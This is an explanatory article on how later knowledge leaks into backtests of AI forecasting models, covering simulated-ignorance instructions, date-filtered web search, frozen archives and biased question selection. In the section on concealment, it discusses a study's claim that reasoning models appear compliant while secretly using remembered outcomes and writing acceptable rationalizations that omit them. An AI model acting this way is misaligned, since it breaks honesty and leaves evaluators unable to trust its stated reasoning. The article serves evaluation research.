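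The comparison between the two groups of models is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap in reasoning models to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that teaches them to reason at length. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also flagship models, while the other group includes small ones such as gpt-oss-20b, which probably retain less from training and so have less to suppress. That group also contains both gpt-oss models, although OpenAI trained them to reason before answering. The difference in clean traces, 98.8% against 98.2%, is too small to be strong evidence.

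Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which is also among the reasoning models here, was far better than ordinary models at giving the answer that fitted a past date. That finding also seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. A model can correctly reject 2021 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics by noticing that the pandemic came after the past date, and still give a probability influenced by its knowledge of the pandemic.

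### Four forecasts in detail

Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with two pairs of questions, answered with written reasoning and the instruction to use nothing from after 2022.

| Question | Labelled as | Model | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any new country join NATO in 2023? | Simulated ignorance | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | Yes | 0.00 |
| Will a country sign the Artemis Accords in June 2025? | True ignorance | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | No | 0.45 |
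| Will Russia and Ukraine have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024? | Simulated ignorance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | No | 0.002 |
| Will Israel and Lebanon have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025? | True ignorance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | Yes | 0.30 |

On the NATO question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new membership and that every other member had already done so. Those two parliaments approved Finland's accession at the end of March 2023, three months after the model's knowledge was supposed to end. The model violated the cutoff openly, so this is a poor example of a clean trace that hides leakage. All the other members had ratified by the end of 2022, and a well-informed forecaster could reasonably have given 0.85 on January 1. That forecast would have scored 0.02, so certainty improved the score by only about 0.02.

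The Artemis Accords are a US-led agreement on principles for exploring space. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated that about one country a month was signing them and used the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for events that occur independently at a steady rate. At one signing a month, the probability of at least one in a given month is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Gemini answered 67%, and no country signed. Li and colleagues call the NATO and Artemis questions structurally identical and attribute the difference in scores to a leaked outcome. But the NATO question concerned a procedure that was nearly complete, while the Artemis question was close to a coin toss. If the estimate of one signing a month was right, 37% of months have none, and even an ideal forecaster would expect to score 0.23 on such a question.

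The Lebanon ceasefire is harder to fit into the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to a report of November 25, 2024 that a 60-day deal was close. It put the chance of a deal at 70% and the chance that it would hold at 60%, and multiplied them to get 42%. The ceasefire began on November 27, before the model's stated cutoff of January 2025, so by the study's rule this is not a case of true ignorance. The model also used news from almost two years after the permitted date, unless the question's background text supplied it. Yet its forecast was only 45%. Evidently, a model may not recall an outcome that predates its stated cutoff, even when it has news from two days before the event.

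These examples show how traces can look, but each pair compares different questions, so the examples can't establish how much later knowledge helped. The case for leakage depends on the averages and on whether the later questions were simply harder.

### Were the later questions harder?

Li and colleagues first checked this against human forecasters, using the Metaculus community's predictions from the first two weeks of each question, before anyone could know the outcome.

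| Forecasters | Earlier questions | Later questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 0.232 | 0.243 | 0.011 |
| Average of the models | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

People found the two sets about equally hard. The models' row, however, appears to come from runs without the instruction, because 0.11 is the baseline score and a difference of 0.13 is far larger than the gaps that Li and colleagues report with the instruction. The human difference of 0.011 should therefore be compared with a gap of about 0.07. This correction weakens the result, but the models' gap is still more than six times as large as the human one.

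A second check compares when each model's scores get worse, because harder questions should hurt all the models from the same date. GPT-5.1's quarterly Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, its stated cutoff, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. Li and colleagues show this for only two of the nine models. Zhang and Stadie also point out that a model knows more about the months close to its cutoff for legitimate reasons, which can produce a similar pattern.

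The same two models also answered questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136. On the later questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.068 ahead to 0.02 behind, a swing of almost 0.09 between models that answered the same questions each time. Neither the difficulty of the questions nor a general difference in ability explains this swing.

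This comparison would be the strongest evidence in the study if the models' cutoff dates were certain. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and DeepSeek has not published one. A model's memory can also end well before its stated cutoff, as Qian and colleagues found for Llama-3.3-70B. If DeepSeek-V3.2 remembered little from the last quarter of 2024, it was about as ignorant of these outcomes as GPT-5.1, and something else must explain its lead. That possibility doesn't refute the comparison. However, the questions compared also fall between the study's two sets, even though those sets together contain all 477 questions. Li and colleagues don't report how many questions they compared or give a margin of error.

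### The trouble with a single simulated date

The instruction always named January 1, 2023. The earlier questions resolved at most 15 months after that date, and the later ones more than two years after it. The later questions would therefore have been much harder for a model that followed the instruction perfectly. At the start of 2023, it might have estimated fairly well whether Finland would join NATO that year, but it could hardly have predicted which countries would sign a space agreement in June 2025. Such a model could show a positive gap, so the gap should not be judged against zero.

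The human scores don't settle this, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened. Nobody asked the Metaculus community in January 2023 to forecast events in 2025, for example. The scores therefore show only that the two sets were equally hard to forecast a short time ahead.

How much the extra distance matters depends on how far the models obeyed the instruction. If they ignored the date and used everything they knew, the distance made no difference, and simulated ignorance failed because they didn't follow the instruction. The averages suggest that the instruction barely affected the later questions, where the models scored about 0.24 without it and, by the arithmetic above, about 0.25 with it. They may have kept using what they knew about 2023 and 2024. But the small change could also be consistent with obeying, because a forecaster that already scores close to 0.25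 would do little worse if it knew less, as long as it isn't overconfident.

The jumps at the models' own cutoffs answer the objection better. The distance from January 2023 grows steadily and is the same for every model, so it can't explain why GPT-5.1 gets worse in one quarter and DeepSeek-V3.2 in another, or the swing between these two models. Distance probably accounts for some of the average gap of 0.07, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

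A better design would move the simulated date with each question, for instance to the day the question opened. The model would then forecast equally far ahead in both sets, and its forecasts could be compared with human forecasts made on the same days. This would also be closer to a backtest, where forecasts are usually dated weeks or months before the resolution. It would not necessarily make simulated ignorance look better, since models are worse at ignoring what happened in the last few months than in the last few years.

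### Concealment, influence or skill

Li and colleagues describe the reasoning models as "appearing compliant without being compliant". In their account, training rewards these models for both acceptable reasoning and correct answers. The models therefore learn what Li and colleagues call rationalization, which is writing an acceptable argument for an outcome they remember but aren't supposed to use.

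A good score with a clean trace has other possible explanations, and the Russia–Ukraine forecast shows how hard they are to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and suggested a rough starting point of 10% to 20%, but its final answer was 4%. This may have been ordinary skill. Many people expected the war to continue, and anyone who gave the ceasefire a low probability would have scored well.

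Or perhaps the model's knowledge that the war did continue lowered its estimate from 15% to 4%, without the outcome appearing as a step in its argument. Something like this happened to Fischhoff's students, who rated the reported ending as more likely even when they tried to disregard it. A language model uses all of its weights to produce each word and number, and nothing in that process guarantees that every influence on the final number appears in the text.

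Concealment would require more, since the model would have to identify the outcome, recognize it as forbidden, use it anyway and leave it out of the explanation. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. The researchers had supplied the hint, so they could compare answers with and without it. Nobody can remove the outcome of a war from a finished model's weights to make a similar comparison. OpenAI and Google also don't show users the full reasoning of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the audit of these models presumably covered only the explanations the models wrote for the reader. The full reasoning may have mentioned the outcome.

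The averages are evidence against ordinary skill as the whole explanation, because skill should not disappear at each model's own cutoff. But they can't show whether a model knowingly leaves the outcome out or is influenced by it without ever forming a statement about it, since both produce the same probabilities and the same text with no mention of the outcome. This distinction doesn't affect the validity of a backtest, because the score is too good in either case, but it does affect the remedy. Training a model to report what it uses might help with deliberate omission, but it would do nothing about the unstated influence.

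A researcher could test whether the written reasons explain a forecast by giving the trace on the Russian ceasefire, with its final probability removed, to a model that really doesn't know the outcome and asking what probability the argument supports. If the answer is usually near 15% where the original model gave 4%, the written reasons don't explain the forecast. This test would still miss cases where later knowledge determined which reasons the original model wrote down.

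Some researchers now scan reasoning traces only as a second check. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses only models whose stated cutoffs come before the questions, and also searches their reasoning for events they couldn't have known about. If a trace mentions a later event, either the stated cutoff is wrong or the search filter failed. If it mentions none, the researchers don't have to treat that as proof that the model was ignorant of what came later.

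### Do newer models still do this?

Li and colleagues published their study in January 2026 and tested models from 2024 and 2025. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) gives a reason to ask whether such results still hold. Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They call a claim expired if the trend put the effect at the end of September 2026 at no more than a fifth of its originally reported size. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

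Most of the expired claims were about things models could not do well, while claims about preferences and judgment lasted longer. In a 2023 study, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied were fake, but recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any.

The failure of simulated ignorance doesn't fit neatly into either group. Newer models are better at following instructions, but the task also gets harder as models improve, because a more capable model has usually memorized more and has a later cutoff, which leaves more information to set aside. Following the instruction more closely may also change a model's statements about its knowledge without changing its accuracy, as with GPT-5 in the tests by Qian and colleagues.

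No one appears to have repeated the comparison of earlier and later questions on the leading models of late 2026. In the nearest equivalent, Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They found no significant jump in any of the four when they compared them with models that had different cutoffs. Their test could miss effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, but jumps of 0.13 and 0.17, like those that Li and colleagues report, should have been visible. A separate comparison with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. This suggests that remembered outcomes near the cutoff do affect at least one newer model, but less than Li and colleagues' results implied.

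A model is also likely to remember least about events just before its cutoff, since people keep writing about an event for months or years. Leakage could therefore be much greater on older questions even if the jump at the cutoff is small. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, reports that testing models on their own knowledge without excluding questions already under way before their cutoffs can substantially overstate their ability, most clearly for GPT-5.4.

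In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found that simply stating a past date can lead a model to draw on what it associates with that period. Jia gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, economic data as published in a given month and asked them to predict the stock market's direction. Some prompts stated the date and others removed every clue to it. Jia measured how much more often a model predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than in 36 calm ones. Stating the date significantly widened this difference in all six models of the 2026 generation, but in none of the three 2024 models where Jia could measure it.

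In another version, Jia attached a false date five and a half years from the true one. The models' pessimism tended to follow the false date. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 45 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones.

This result reflects more than leakage, since an analyst in late 2008 would also have been gloomy, and a model given the date can legitimately draw on earlier news. Jia notes that the effect need not involve recall of the actual outcome, and the test records the direction of predictions, not their accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the instruction itself. A researcher who tells a model to answer as of September 2008 has to mention that date, and in newer models the mention seems to activate more of what the model has learned about the period, including what came next.

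*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) still uses this instruction, telling GPT-5.1 to answer as if the forecast date were the present and not to "use knowledge of events or outcomes after that date". GPT-5.1 was one of the models that still had a gap under such an instruction in January. If the forecast dates fall after the model's knowledge ends, the instruction is harmless but adds little, because the dates already protect the test. The model can also search the web, and an instruction about its memory doesn't keep later information out of the search results, so the researchers separately restrict those results by date.

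## Date-restricted search and frozen archives

Researchers who restrict a model's web search by date usually rely on the search engine's date filter. Google's "before:" operator limits results to pages from before a given day, and DuckDuckGo and Bing let users set a date range. The search engine compares this limit with the date it has on record for each page. It doesn't check whether the text is that old, and anyone who follows the link gets the page as it is today.

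### What gets past a date filter

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses real questions from Metaculus to trace several ways that later information gets past a date filter. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A search limited to earlier pages returned a missile-test database dated 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. The search also returned a 2016 article. Its text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

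Some systems also read the date printed on each page and discard pages that are too recent. This check fails if the printed date is wrong. For a question about whether another country would join NATO, one page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

A search result can reveal the answer just as well by omission. Another question, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war. The page's address includes the date June 2025, so the filter seems to have let through a page that did not exist on the forecast date.

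Other search engines have the same problem. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested the search engine Brave with an agent, a model that plans and runs its own searches. The agent had to forecast, as of January 30, 2026, which country's skier would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a page from a fan-written encyclopedia that was dated January 9 but named all three medallists from the race, which took place in February.

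### Results ranked with hindsight

Even if a date filter worked perfectly, the search engine would still rank the results using present-day information. Paleka and colleagues take this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who suggested in 2024 that articles may rank higher if later events made them important. Suppose two articles from the same week disagree about whether one country will attack another. If the attack comes, people link to the article that predicted it and forget the other. A model that searches the topic years later, with the correct date limit, finds the accurate prediction at the top. Both articles are authentic, so a researcher who inspects them will find nothing wrong.

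Paleka and colleagues looked for this effect by searching for terms that later became famous. Their search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, returned one proven leak and one suspected leak. The first result was a misdated page that contained later information. The second was an article about how the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president, works. They argue that this article was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. That overstates the case, because the law already required Congress to count the electoral votes on January 6. Still, such an article is an odd second result for a search on a bare date.

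The "wuhan" search, which gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology in results from before December 2018, is also a suspected case. So is a search for "October 7", limited to dates before 2022, that returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. By comparison, a search for "June 18" with the same limit returned no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. A search for "TV show fantasy", limited to dates before 2011, prominently returned a discussion of *Game of Thrones*, which the researchers describe as only a book at the time.

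Some of these results have ordinary explanations. An Arab–Israeli war began on October 6, 1973, and HBO had announced its *Game of Thrones* series in 2010. Paleka and colleagues say they can only hypothesize about such cases. Proving the effect would require running the same searches on Google as it was in 2018, which no outsider can do. But the mechanism is plausible, because search engines rank pages partly by what people have linked to and clicked on.

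They suggest ranking old pages with a tool that has no knowledge of later events. This could be a simple formula that counts matching words, or an older embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Either might give much worse search results.

### How often the filter fails

El Lahib and colleagues measured how common leakage is, using 393 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine and downloaded each page's current text, keeping only the most relevant passages of very long pages.

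OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then looked for later information on each page and graded it from 0 to 4. The model was given the correct answer so that it could judge whether the page revealed it. A 1 means that the later information is on the subject but doesn't help, a 2 is a weak hint, a 3 is a major hint, and a 4 means that the page reveals the answer. The grading instructions give the example of a question about whether two countries will ratify a treaty. A page showing that a ratification bill has reached one country's parliament gets a 3. A page with an official register showing that one of the countries isn't eligible to ratify gets a 4, because that settles the question. An omission never counts for more than 3.

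| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Pages were more likely to contain later information when the forecast date was older, presumably because they had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021 contained such information, compared with 27% for those opened in 2025. The audit included no questions opened in 2024.

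A question counts as leaked if even one of its roughly 100 pages leaks, so even rare grading errors could inflate the number of leaked questions. Two people graded 134 of the pages, and the model's grades matched theirs on 76%, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same. The model gave 23 of these pages the top grade. The two people agreed with that grade on 18 and gave the other five a 3. So the 41% and 55% may be somewhat too high, but the questions counted in them probably had at least a major leak. A system that reads only ten pages per question would find fewer leaks, although an agent that searches repeatedly can easily read 100.

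El Lahib and colleagues tested how much the leaks help by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. For each question, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Average Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages graded 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
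| Only pages graded 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages graded 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The paper's summary gives these results as 0.24 without leaks and 0.10 with them. A model that has just read the answer still averages 0.129, but the median is close to zero, so a few confident mistakes must account for most of the average. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes misread a page, and that the additional pages graded 3 helped it avoid this. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may also have misread some pages the same way both times.

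The drop in Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11 is larger than the error leaks would cause in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose only questions that had a page with the answer, and they gave the model the leaky pages alone, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of others. If the score fell by 0.134 on 41% of questions and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by about 0.055. This estimate is rough, because clean pages might dilute the effect and pages with major hints would add to it on other questions.

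The clean pages didn't help at all, so some of the improvement in forecasts that earlier work credited to search may have come from leaks. But the model may also have struggled with more than 70 pages at once, and the pages left after removing every leak may not be a fair sample of what a forecaster could have read at the time.

### Deleting the leaks

To prevent leaks, another model can read the search results and delete every page with later information, but Paleka and colleagues explain that this can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an article from March says a merger will probably go through. In June a regulator blocks the merger, and the publisher adds this to the article. A forecaster in March would have read the original, incorrect prediction. In the backtest, the filter deletes the updated article, so the model never sees that misleading evidence.

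Deletion removes good evidence too, so the error can go in either direction. But the surviving pages are probably not a random sample, because publishers have more reason to update an article when something happens than when nothing does. The number of surviving pages may therefore depend on the outcome.

Kevin Murphy's 2026 system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses several methods to keep out information from after the forecast date. It applies Brave's date filter to searches, and then Google's small model Gemini 3 Flash reads each result and deletes those that contain later information. When the agent looks up share prices or Wikipedia articles, its tools return only values or versions from before the forecast date. The system also blocks any web address that appears in the question or its resolution criteria, because that page may display the outcome.

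Murphy had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 search results from questions with a forecast date of October 26, 2025. The table compares Grok's judgments with the filter's decisions.

| Grok's judgment | Kept by the filter | Deleted by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No later information | 1,354 | 577 |
| Later information | 21 | 320 |

If Grok's labels are correct, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks, and only 1.5% of the results that reached the agent contained later information. The 21 leaks it missed were spread across 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search. The filter also deleted 30% of the clean results, and nearly two thirds of what it deleted was clean.

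Neither model is a reliable judge of dates. Gemini deleted a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it contained the phrase "June 2025". Grok wrongly counted a report on Ethiopia as a leak because of the title of a link to a later report. The Dijon mistake is more worrying for a forecasting test, because articles about plans, schedules and expectations naturally mention dates after the forecast date. If the filter tends to delete such articles, it removes some of the evidence a forecaster needs most.

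All these protections apply to the content of a page or data series. They don't change how Brave ranks its results, so a page can pass every check and still rank highly because of later events.

### Collecting the pages before the outcome

A frozen archive avoids most of these problems because someone saves the pages before the outcome exists. *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, does this separately for each question. While a question is still open, research agents search the web for everything relevant, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. They usually find 10,000 to 20,000 pages, and the company stores the text. After the question resolves, the company can test any forecasting agent on it. The agent searches the stored pages much as it would search the web, but has no internet connection.

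Sidebars and "last updated" notices in such an archive don't leak later information because they also date from the time of capture. The choice of pages can't depend on the outcome either, which is an advantage over deleting leaks later.

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark, which had about 150 questions and 1.5 million archived pages. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the system ranked results with live Google searches and then returned only pages in the archive. The text was therefore frozen, but the ranking could still reflect later events, a limitation that Wildman and colleagues acknowledged.

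A larger archive mainly gives more precision. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* that the second version, with 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, can detect accuracy differences of 0.004 Brier points. A leak worth even a tenth of the 0.055 estimated above would be larger than that. Such precision is hard to get from live tournaments, where, as FutureSearch points out, nobody can rerun last quarter's questions with an older prompt to see whether a change helped.

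The third version has 2,386 questions, of which 2,015 have a yes-or-no answer and the rest ask for a number. Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, which republishes the results, gives an earlier count of 1,907. On the leaderboard for June to August 2026, FutureSearch lists its own best system first, with a score of 0.112 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.116 overall. A system that scores 0.17 on another benchmark could be as good or better, because the questions here may be easier. FutureSearch's agents may have a small advantage, since the archive contains what similar agents looked up.

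Wang and colleagues object that an agent can research only what an archive's creators chose to collect, so it can't reach relevant evidence they left out. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) similarly objects that agents working with frozen pages can't interact with the web as they normally would. Both objections matter for estimating how well an agent would do in practice. For a test of foresight, though, missing evidence is a safer problem than leakage, because it usually makes a forecaster look worse than it is, whereas leakage makes it look better.

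A frozen archive does not change what a model already knows, so the forecast date must still fall after the training cutoff. FutureSearch says this leaves a few months for the best current models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025, so it can make a real forecast of the November 2025 New York mayoral election from an archive captured before the vote. Wildman and colleagues planned from the start to keep adding questions as training cutoffs advance.

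### Releasing the news day by day

Most backtests ask for one forecast per question, but real forecasters change their minds as news comes in. FutureSim replays the first three months of 2026 to test how well an agent updates its forecasts. Its 330 questions, which a language model wrote from Al Jazeera articles, resolve between January 1 and March 28. The agent starts on December 24, 2025 with about 7.1 million news articles. Each time it moves to the next day, the program adds that day's articles, for a total of about 244,000 added by the end. The agent can revise any forecast until the question resolves, and it then learns the answer.

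The articles come from Common Crawl's news collection, which stores each article as it was on the day of capture. The agent works in a closed environment with no access to the web or to folders with later dates, and the search tool also blocks later dates. To keep later knowledge out of the search ranking, Goel and colleagues used an embedding model that finished training in mid-2025, so it could not have learned which articles would matter in early 2026. This is one of the remedies Paleka and colleagues had proposed.

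The questions have no list of options. For example, one asks who will become prime minister of Nepal, and the agent has to think of the candidates. It can name up to five outcomes and give each a probability. The score extends the Brier score to several outcomes and reverses it, so higher is better:

skill score = 1 − Σ (*p* − *y*)²

The sum covers every outcome the agent named, plus the true one if the agent missed it. As before, *y* is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. The Seahawks won, so the score is 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. An agent that gives no forecast scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1.

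GPT-5.5 did best, but its most likely answer was right for only 25% of the questions. Several open-weight models scored below zero in their standard setup and would have done better by not answering. When Goel and colleagues removed the daily articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. When they gave it each question separately, one day before the resolution, it reached 31.2%, about twice its accuracy when it saw only the results of a single search for the question's title. So research can help a good deal even when later information is blocked, at least for a strong model that searches several times.

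On the question about Nepal, GPT-5.5's forecasts followed the prices on the prediction market Polymarket but lagged slightly behind. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to the news archive, which is less fresh than what traders read and has no social media posts.

An archive with correct dates can still contain the answer if the question's resolution date is later than the date the answer became available. One discarded question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on April 13, 2026. The body named Mexico in a public notice in January, and GPT-5.5 with web access concluded that an attentive reader could have worked it out by November 2025. An agent that answers "Mexico" in March has looked up a fact rather than made a forecast. Goel and colleagues therefore had models search for the earliest date on which each answer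 was available. They changed the resolution dates to match and removed questions whose answers were available before January 2026.

### A date check on every call

Ye and colleagues built their Hindcast archive from Reddit, where people comment on events as they develop. The archive contains about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026 and stored in monthly copies that later edits do not change. The questions are 216 yes-or-no markets from Polymarket.

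The agent has five tools for searching posts, opening a post or comment, reading a discussion and looking through an author's history. Each call includes the forecast date, and the database returns only documents written before it. The search tool also skips every month after the forecast date, so a later post could appear in a search only if both checks failed. These checks don't depend on the model following an instruction to ignore later knowledge.

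Later events could still have slightly influenced which posts are in the archive, because Ye and colleagues left out posts with a voting score below 5 or with fewer than three comments, and readers may have added some of those votes and comments after the forecast date. This probably matters little, since most people react to a Reddit post within days.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, all of which predate the period the markets cover. They ran each model five times using its own knowledge and five times with the archive, then averaged the runs for each condition. The table shows five of the nine models.

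| Model | Brier score without the archive | Brier score with the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

The archive improved the scores of eight models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the exception, perhaps because its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence. A better Brier score didn't always mean better judgment. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right side in 66% of markets without the archive and 60% with it. Its score still improved because its wrong answers became less confident, and a wrong answer at 0.55 is penalized much less than one at 0.95.

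The benefit also depended on the subject. Ye and colleagues counted how often the archive turned a wrong answer into a right one, and subtracted the cases where it did the reverse. Across eight models, the net result was +16 for sports and +12 for awards, but −31 for entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would be number one that week, and the answer is usually no. The models mostly answered no without the archive, but with it they treated fans' excited posts about a new release as evidence that the song would reach number one.

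### Does Hindcast flatter retrieval?

These results depend on how Ye and colleagues chose the 216 markets. They started with 3,427 markets that had resolved yes or no. For each one, Qwen3-32B searched the archive as of the day the market closed and graded the evidence it found. The top grade, "strong", meant explicit and specific evidence for the side that turned out to be right. Ye and colleagues kept only markets rated "strong" overall.

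They had a sensible reason for this, since a market that nobody on Reddit discussed can't show how well a model uses Reddit. But the test also favors markets where the posts pointed to the right outcome. Imagine 100 widely discussed markets, with posts that point to the right outcome in 60 and the wrong one in 40. A model that always believes the posts is right 60% of the time. If a researcher keeps only the 60 markets where the posts were right, the same model is right every time. The prompt for the final forecast even includes an instruction to follow the posts: "Clear asymmetry: move the prior toward the stronger side."

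The selection can't have been as extreme as in this example, because the best model with the archive was right in only 73% of markets, and the entertainment markets passed the selection despite their misleading posts. The overall rating measures the quality of the evidence separately from its direction, so some markets with strong evidence for the wrong side may also have passed. Still, choosing markets this way favours retrieval. Qwen3-32B, which graded the evidence for the selection, also later gained most from the archive, which is suspicious. The agent sorts its evidence with the same scale, so Qwen3-32B was tested largely on markets where it had already recognised good evidence for the right answer.

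Balancing the outcomes may have added to the advantage. Of the original 3,427 markets, 83% resolved no, but Ye and colleagues chose 106 that resolved yes and 110 that resolved no. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and always gives yes a 17% chance, would score about 0.14 on the original markets but 0.35 on the balanced ones. A model that relies on this base rate therefore does worse on the balanced set, which makes it easier for the archive to improve on the model's own forecast. Excited posts about new songs would probably do more damage in the original mix, where far more markets resolved no.

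Ye and colleagues set the forecast date to the day before each market closes, or to January 31, 2026, when the archive ends, if the market closed later. Most of the 216 markets closed after that date, and the median gap between forecast date and closing is 23 days. The day-before rule therefore affects only a minority of markets. It could still make those too easy and inflate the scores, because the day before closing, the result may be almost certain, or even public if the market stays open for a while after the event.

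Ye and colleagues also varied the forecast date for two of the models, setting it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each market's life, or at the end. The benefit of the archive hardly changed. With the archive, Qwen3-8B scored 0.216 at the earliest date and 0.215 at the latest. This is evidence against the idea that late forecasts explain the gain, but the later dates are a weak test. For a market that closed in late February, the last two forecast dates could both fall after the archive ends, so the model would have had the same posts both times. The markets were also still selected as ones where Qwen3-32B found strong evidence, whatever the forecast date.

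A fairer selection would ignore the outcome. Researchers could keep every market whose subject was discussed in some minimum number of posts before the forecast date, including markets where Reddit users were confidently wrong.

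## Leakage through the choice of questions and wrong cutoff dates

Ye and colleagues could use only markets that had already resolved, because nobody can score a forecast without an outcome. Every backtest has this requirement, and it can reveal answers by itself. Some questions can resolve early in only one way, so anyone who knows that such a question resolved early also knows the answer.

### Questions that could resolve only one way

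One example is Paleka and colleagues' question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer could not be known to be "yes" until her 100th birthday in April 2026, but it could become "no" on any day before then, and it did when she died in September 2022. So if the question appeared in a 2025 backtest, its answer had to be "no".

If a question asks whether something will happen before a distant deadline and it resolves early, the answer is usually yes. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve before 2036 only if the war breaks out. Paleka and colleagues found this question in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, who kept questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 but didn't remove those that could have stayed open longer. At least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that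 had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by then.

If a model would normally score 0.25 on such questions and scores 0 by deducing the answer, its average improves by about 0.01 in the first dataset and 0.025 in the second. But the selection of questions distorts scores even if no model deduces answers this way. A forecaster who gave the Sudanese war a 20% chance scores 0.64, although 20% may have been a sensible estimate. Similar questions about wars that haven't broken out are still open, so the dataset excludes them and forecasters get no credit for low estimates on them. The test therefore favors models that overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

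Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the evaluation. The researcher therefore has to check the question's deadline as well as the date it resolved. In a 2025 backtest, a question asking if a war would start "before 2036" fails this check and one asking if it would start "before 2024" passes, whether or not the war happened.

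This rule is easy to break. For their benchmark with a forecast date of July 1, 2026, Wang and colleagues took 33 questions from Polymarket, keeping markets that were open on that day and resolved within the evaluation window. This filter alone would admit a market with a much later deadline that resolved early, though experts made the final selection and may have removed such cases. Models wrote the other 254 questions. Across the whole benchmark, the median deadline is 62 days after the forecast date, and the latest is 184 days after it, at the end of December. The benchmark appeared in October, so a question with that latest deadline presumably had an answer by then only because it resolved early.

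### Questions written from later news

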